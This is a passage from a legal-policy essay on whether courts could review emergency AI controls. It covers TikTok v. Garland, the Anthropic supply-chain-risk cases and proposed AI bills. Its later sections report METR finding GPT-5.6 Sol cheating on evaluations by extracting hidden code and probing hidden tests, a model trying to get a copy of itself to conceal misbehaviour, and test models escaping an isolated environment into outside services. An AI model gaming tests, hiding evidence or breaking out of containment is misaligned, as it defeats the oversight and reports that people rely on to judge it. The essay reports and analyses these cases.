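In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The government argued that China could force ByteDance to hand over data on about 170 million American users. It also gave the courts classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The justices said they relied only on the public record, which described how much data the app collected and how Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state. They gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about what China might do. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not considered the secret evidence, because using it against a party who cannot see it raises serious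 constitutional concerns.

The reasons for this ruling are public, so anyone can read them and disagree. Three days after it, the new President, Donald Trump, told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban for 75 days, and he then extended the delay several times. Readers can compare that delay with the danger described in the public record. But the justices could ignore the classified evidence because they thought the government should win without it, so they did not have to decide what a court should do when the public evidence is too weak and the government says the secret evidence is conclusive.

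### The designation of Anthropic

A 2026 dispute tested how judges treat security claims about AI. American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. The Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He formally did so on March 3 under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

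In the first case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. She accepted that the government was owed deference on national security, but found that its whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining claim was that it could no longer trust a company that criticized it in the press.

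Lin then compared the claim with the government's conduct, much as Bingham had. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed the company's chief executive about their contract talks, saying "I think we are very close here". By April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on a new model. Lin concluded that officials had not feared sabotage and had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism.

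The second case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided the coal plant case. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the challenge. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized and necessary, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

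Lin and the D.C. Circuit reached different results partly because they applied different statutes. The statute Lin applied concerned the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The one before the D.C. Circuit also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority held that this does not require bad intent. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the statute before the D.C. Circuit does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

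The two courts disagreed about the facts behind Anthropic's constitutional claims. Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had shown no urgency that excused not hearing from the company first. The D.C. Circuit majority saw the designation as a response to the failed contract talks, and accepted that it was urgent because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticizes both findings, pointing out that the government kept using Claude after the designation.

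That continued use weakens the claim of urgency but does not refute it, because an army cannot safely remove software from all its systems overnight. The majority's broad reading of the statute is harder to defend, because it does little to limit the government. If a supplier counts as a risk because it might build in its own restrictions, few AI companies could show that they pose no risk. The designation has no end date, so Anthropic cannot wait for it to lapse.

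Lin permanently barred the government from enforcing the first designation, but the second is still in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still undecided two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

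Anthropic could answer the claim about remote access because it knew how its product worked and, at least after it sued, could read the memo. If the government had kept the memo secret, a judge reading it alone might have been alarmed by its warning about hidden backdoors and had no engineer to explain what was wrong with that warning.

### When only the judge can check

A judge who reads the secret evidence may reach a better decision, but other people cannot tell whether she has. If she upholds an emergency for reasons given in a closed judgment, people who distrust the government must take the court's word as well as the government's. Someone who challenges the next renewal cannot read her reasons to see what has changed. If she rules that the emergency is over, officials can say that the public doesn't know how serious the danger is, and she cannot answer them without revealing the evidence.

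One way to reduce this problem is to require the government to make a public case strong enough to justify its powers, and to have the judge read the secret material only to check whether it contradicts that case. A court could then have confirmed Bingham's inference that the closed evidence did not change the picture. This rule would protect the public from an emergency that rests on secret evidence alone, and it might expose a government whose own analysts privately believe the danger has passed. The drawback is that a government facing a real threat would lose in court if it had no safe way to describe that threat in public.

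## Whether a court could find that an AI risk period is over

In the two Anthropic cases, judges had to decide whether one company was a risky supplier. Courts would face a much larger question if a government took control of all advanced AI in the country and a developer later asked for a ruling that the danger had passed. Supporters of such control often describe it as temporary. They fear companies will build AI capable of causing a catastrophe before anyone knows how to make it safe, and they think exceptional control is justified during this AI risk period.

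### How the proposed pauses would end

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law of this kind. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the law would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency was "up and running" and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

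A judge could decide whether that pause had ended by checking whether the agency existed and had set its rules, without assessing how dangerous AI was. But the pause would end because permanent regulation had begun, whether or not the danger had passed, so a developer that won such a case would still need the agency's approval.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new AI data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes its termination clause, which keeps the moratorium in place until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates" it, so a court could not end it sooner. The text released by his office also quotes a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a ban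 on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. If a law used those words, a judge could use opinion polls to assess public support, but would have to decide how many dissenting scientists would prevent a consensus.

Company leaders have proposed other conditions. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in late November 2026 that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each new level of capability. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself and promised that his company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. If a law required such a wait, a court could enforce it by checking dates.

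### Which American emergency powers could reach AI

No President appears to have declared an emergency over AI by early December 2026. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate on December 2, but Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the President can declare one under the National Emergencies Act. Sanders's bill had not moved since it went to a committee in September. He plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

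If a President did declare an emergency, he could use IEEPA, the statute Trump used for his first tariffs, to block exports of AI chips or a foreign company's dealings with an American developer. But IEEPA is meant for foreign threats, so it is a poor basis for stopping an American company from training a model in Texas for American customers. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the government could put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, which makes it an awkward basis for ordering a company to stop work.

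Governors may have broader powers. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that many state statutes cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. These statutes often let a governor suspend regulatory laws, restrict movement and take over private property. California is the most interesting case because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there and its courts have accepted prison overcrowding as an emergency. A governor who used California's Act against an AI company would also have a duty to end the emergency as soon as conditions warranted.

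The Cato Institute wants legislatures to set limits before such an emergency happens. A technical body independent of the company involved might have to confirm the danger, the declaration would lapse within perhaps 14 days unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. These rules would prevent an emergency from continuing by default, but they don't specify how weak the new evidence must be before the emergency has to end.

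### "While advanced AI poses a grave threat"

Suppose Congress puts the training of the largest AI models under a new federal authority. Two years later, the authority has approved only government projects, and a developer with an idle data centre sues. There has been no serious AI accident for eighteen months. The authority's scientists estimate that without the controls the chance of a catastrophe would be one in fifty each year, while the developer's expert says one in a thousand. The wording of the law determines what the judge has to decide.

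If the controls last "while advanced AI poses a grave threat", the judge must first decide which AI the law means. If the law means the models that exist today, the developer has a good argument that the threat is over. If it also covers the models companies would build without the controls, the threat could last for as long as people know how to build them, and a temporary law would become nearly permanent. The Australian judges in *Foster* rejected that kind of reasoning about the effects of war.

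The judge must also decide what counts as grave. According to the Cato Institute, at a conference in October 2026 one employee of a leading AI company speculated about swarms of AI agents shutting down hospital systems, and another about agents taking control of weapons. Lord Hoffmann, who thought al-Qaeda could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation, might have distinguished between those dangers. Even a yearly chance of one in a thousand may be grave if the catastrophe would kill millions, so the developer could lose even if the judge accepted its expert's figure.

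*Chastleton* is the closest precedent, because there too a law depended on facts that might change. But Holmes could rely on common knowledge that the wartime workers had gone home, and there is no similar common knowledge about AI risk. Quiet years are weak evidence, as they were for blackouts. Even without any controls, it would take about 120 quiet years in a row to favour the developer's estimate by ten to one. The eighteen quiet months are even weaker evidence because the controls were in force, a problem that also divided the justices in *Shelby County*. Because Congress named neither a date nor an event, a judge could reasonably follow Frankfurter's footnote in *Ludecke* and conclude that Congress had left politicians to decide when the period ends.

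### "Until the responsible official certifies safety"

Under the second law, the judge checks whether the official has signed a certificate. If not, the controls continue, as identity cards did in *Willcock v Muckle*. The developer would have to show that the law requires the official to sign. Under the California court's reasoning in the power crisis case, the developer would win only if no reasonable official could refuse, which would be very hard to show while respected scientists still disagreed.

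The official has strong reasons to keep refusing to certify that AI is safe. People will blame her if she certifies it and a disaster follows, but few will notice the main harm of refusing for too long, which is that medicines and other products are never invented. Congress could counter this by requiring her to decide every six months and explain her decision, so that a court could enforce the deadline and review her reasons. It should also give the job to the head of an agency, because the Administrative Procedure Act's test of reasonableness does not apply to the President.

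An official might also certify too early that the risk period is over. A President who disliked the controls could appoint someone to sign the certificate on the first day. The people suing would then be those who feared AI, much as states sued in 2022 to keep the Title 42 expulsions going. A judge could review the reasons for issuing a certificate as easily as the reasons for refusing one, but a member of the public who fears a catastrophe would struggle to show the personal harm required for standing.

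### "Until named tests are passed"

The third law looks the most promising, because it works like New York's 5% vacancy rule. Congress chooses the test and the passing mark, so the judge does not have to decide what counts as grave. Suppose the law lifts its restrictions on any model whose "time horizon" is below 24 hours.

The time horizon is an existing measure developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 were eight hours or longer (METR 2026), so a figure near the legal limit would depend heavily on a few dozen tasks.

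In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would grade its work. The result depended on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
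|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compared the problem to a scale that reads 130 pounds when you're barefoot and over 3,000 when you're in boots.

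The 24-hour limit would exempt the model under the first figure but not under the other two. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring METR's usual method, but that would reward cheating. The method counts each cheating attempt as a failure, so a model that cheats more appears less capable, even though the ability to break into a test's hidden files is part of what makes an AI system dangerous. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

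METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. A judge could find that reasoning convincing if an expert explained it. But a law that sets a numerical threshold would not let the court rely on an expert's overall judgment, which in this case was more reliable than any of the numbers.

Congress could instead choose a behavioural test, lifting the controls once a model had gone through months of trials without deceiving its testers or evading restrictions. But a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have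 learned to avoid detection. The law would then end the controls on a result that METR would find hard to interpret. This problem did not arise when Kingston's landlords and officials argued about which flats were vacant, because inspecting a flat does not change whether it is vacant.

The tests also go out of date. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A law that named the January tasks would have relied on an outdated test within a year. Congress could let the authority update the tests,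 but then the authority could choose a test that kept its powers in force.

### Named thresholds and new models

A dispute over one of Anthropic's own safety thresholds shows how hard it can be to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) explains that the company planned to have stricter security and monitoring by the time its AI sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said its models had not reached that point. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A judge deciding whether the pace had doubled could use that estimate to support either answer.

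METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, but agreed with the company that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. A law that named such a threshold could therefore keep exceptional controls on models that both the company and its outside reviewers considered fairly safe.

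Experts also disagreed about what would happen next. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. He was surprised that others had not seen the acceleration coming, and noted that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. When well-informed forecasts prove so wrong within months, an authority can reasonably argue for caution, but it cannot expect a court to treat the authority's own forecast as settled.

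A new model can reopen the question soon after a court has answered it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A court as slow as the one in the coal plant case would be assessing models the company had long since replaced. A judge could sensibly limit her ruling to the models in evidence and leave the government to make a new case about the next one, but this would free only those models from control and would not end the AI risk period.

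### Who holds the evidence

The companies that build the newest AI models hold most of the evidence about them. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk. His second reason is a serious one for a court, because a public hearing on whether AI is still dangerous might reveal details that increase the danger.

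Some of the measures are also the companies' ratings of themselves. In informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and found that the risk report based partly on that survey did not adequately support the report's conclusion.

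Outside reviewers have depended on the companies' permission to publish. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's August report. Neither company appears to have used these powers to change a conclusion, and METR accepts no payment for the work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But a court would want assurance that a reviewer had been free to publish unfavorable findings.

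The companies also decide when to disclose accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It acknowledged only later that the same system had reached four other services, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports. A judge ruling between the two announcements would have had an incomplete account of the most relevant incident.

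The American government has had little independent access to developers' models. An order Trump signed in June 2026 lets developers share models with the government before releasing them but does not require it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The federal authority in the example would presumably be able to demand data from every company. The developer that sued would still know only its own models, so it could show that they were safe but not whether its rivals' models were.

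### What a court's own experts could add

American federal judges can appoint their own expert witnesses, whom both sides may question. English judges can sit with an assessor, an expert who helps them understand technical evidence. In either country, a court can order a party to disclose documents and can restrict who may read them.

An expert with the records of GPT-5.6 Sol's test runs could look at each suspicious attempt, decide whether it was cheating and explain to the judge why the three figures differ so widely. She could also check whether the authority had ignored a newer test or quoted only the results that suited it. A court could order a company to disclose what it had redacted or left out of its first account of an accident. A company that lied to a court would risk much heavier penalties than one that published a misleading blog post.

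Disclosure would not resolve all the uncertainty, however, because METR's reviewers had already read the evidence that Anthropic redacted and wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A court that obtained the same files would start with the uncertainty METR still had after 11 weeks. Further tests might reduce it, but only if someone had invented a test that the models could not recognize.

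A court would also have trouble finding a neutral expert, because many people who understand the most advanced models work for their developers or need the developers' permission to study them. The judge might appoint two experts with different views, but she would have to choose between them. If the parties cannot cross-examine an assessor, his advice is riskier than a witness's testimony, because a judge who does not understand the subject may simply adopt his opinion. No expert can tell her how large a risk of catastrophe the law should tolerate.

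### The case for letting courts rule

Courts could rule credibly if they examined how the government decided to keep its powers and left others to estimate the danger. Pillard took this approach in the Campbell case. A judge reviewing the AI authority could check whether it had considered the latest models, met its deadline and explained why it disagreed with independent testers. The judge could also check whether its latest decision merely repeated the previous one.

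METR's work is some evidence that this is possible. In May, it said that Anthropic's report did not support its conclusion, and it did not have to prove the conclusion wrong to say so. Its reviewers were specialists, but several of the faults they found, such as a poor sample and a badly framed question, are ones judges already look for in surveys, as Halligan did in Kingston.

This kind of review is limited because a government with good scientists can always write a thorough report. But it can still catch careless renewals, which are common, and an official who must explain herself in public may give up a power she can no longer defend. A developer could also use the authority's earlier reasons to challenge a later renewal. If the authority said in January that it needed the controls until a particular safeguard existed, and the safeguard existed by July, it would need a new reason to keep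 them.

A judge who found that the government had not justified its powers would not be ruling that AI was safe, so she could leave the controls in force for sixty days while the authority decided again. Critics would say that this does not end the controls, because the authority could produce new reasons on the fifty-ninth day. Congress would have to prevent that itself, for instance by providing that the controls lapse if the authority fails twice to justify them.

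### The case against

If a judge wrongly ended controls on AI, the error could be impossible to correct. A company might train a dangerous model within months and release its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, and no later court could recover every copy. Amazon released the weights of a model with 1.1 trillion parameters this way in December 2026. By contrast, when the Australian High Court ended petrol rationing, the states could bring it back. Wrongly keeping the controls on AI for another six months would usually do less harm than wrongly ending them, so a judge who was unsure should leave them in force.

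This argument is strong enough to justify caution about the remedy. A court could first allow companies to release smaller models, or to train a model but not publish its weights, and then look at what happened. But a model that behaves well in a small trial might behave differently when it has more opportunity to do harm, so gradual release would do more to limit the harm from a mistake than to help the judge assess the risk.

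If a court accepts the argument at every renewal, it would also justify extending emergency powers indefinitely, because some small chance of an irreversible disaster will always remain. Exceptional control can itself become hard to reverse. A government that alone controlled the most capable AI might use it to weaken its opponents, and emergency powers can delay the election that was supposed to check them, as happened under Indira Gandhi's government in 1976. A court that considers only the danger of releasing AI will underestimate the danger of leaving it under such a government's control.

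The other main objection is that one party holds the evidence. A developer that controls the best evidence about its own models can choose what to show, and the judge may never learn what is missing. A court could respond by ruling against any party that withheld important evidence. This rule would work well against a developer, which could disclose its test results or lose. Applied to the government, it could lead a court to lift restrictions on a dangerous system because officials withheld evidence to protect an informant. A special advocate with his own technical expert could reduce the need to choose between protecting the informant and keeping the restrictions, provided the court also let him examine the models.

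Even complete disclosure by both sides might leave out the most important model. The most capable system in the country could belong to a company that is not a party to the case. The judge could order that company to produce its records, but only if she knew the system existed.
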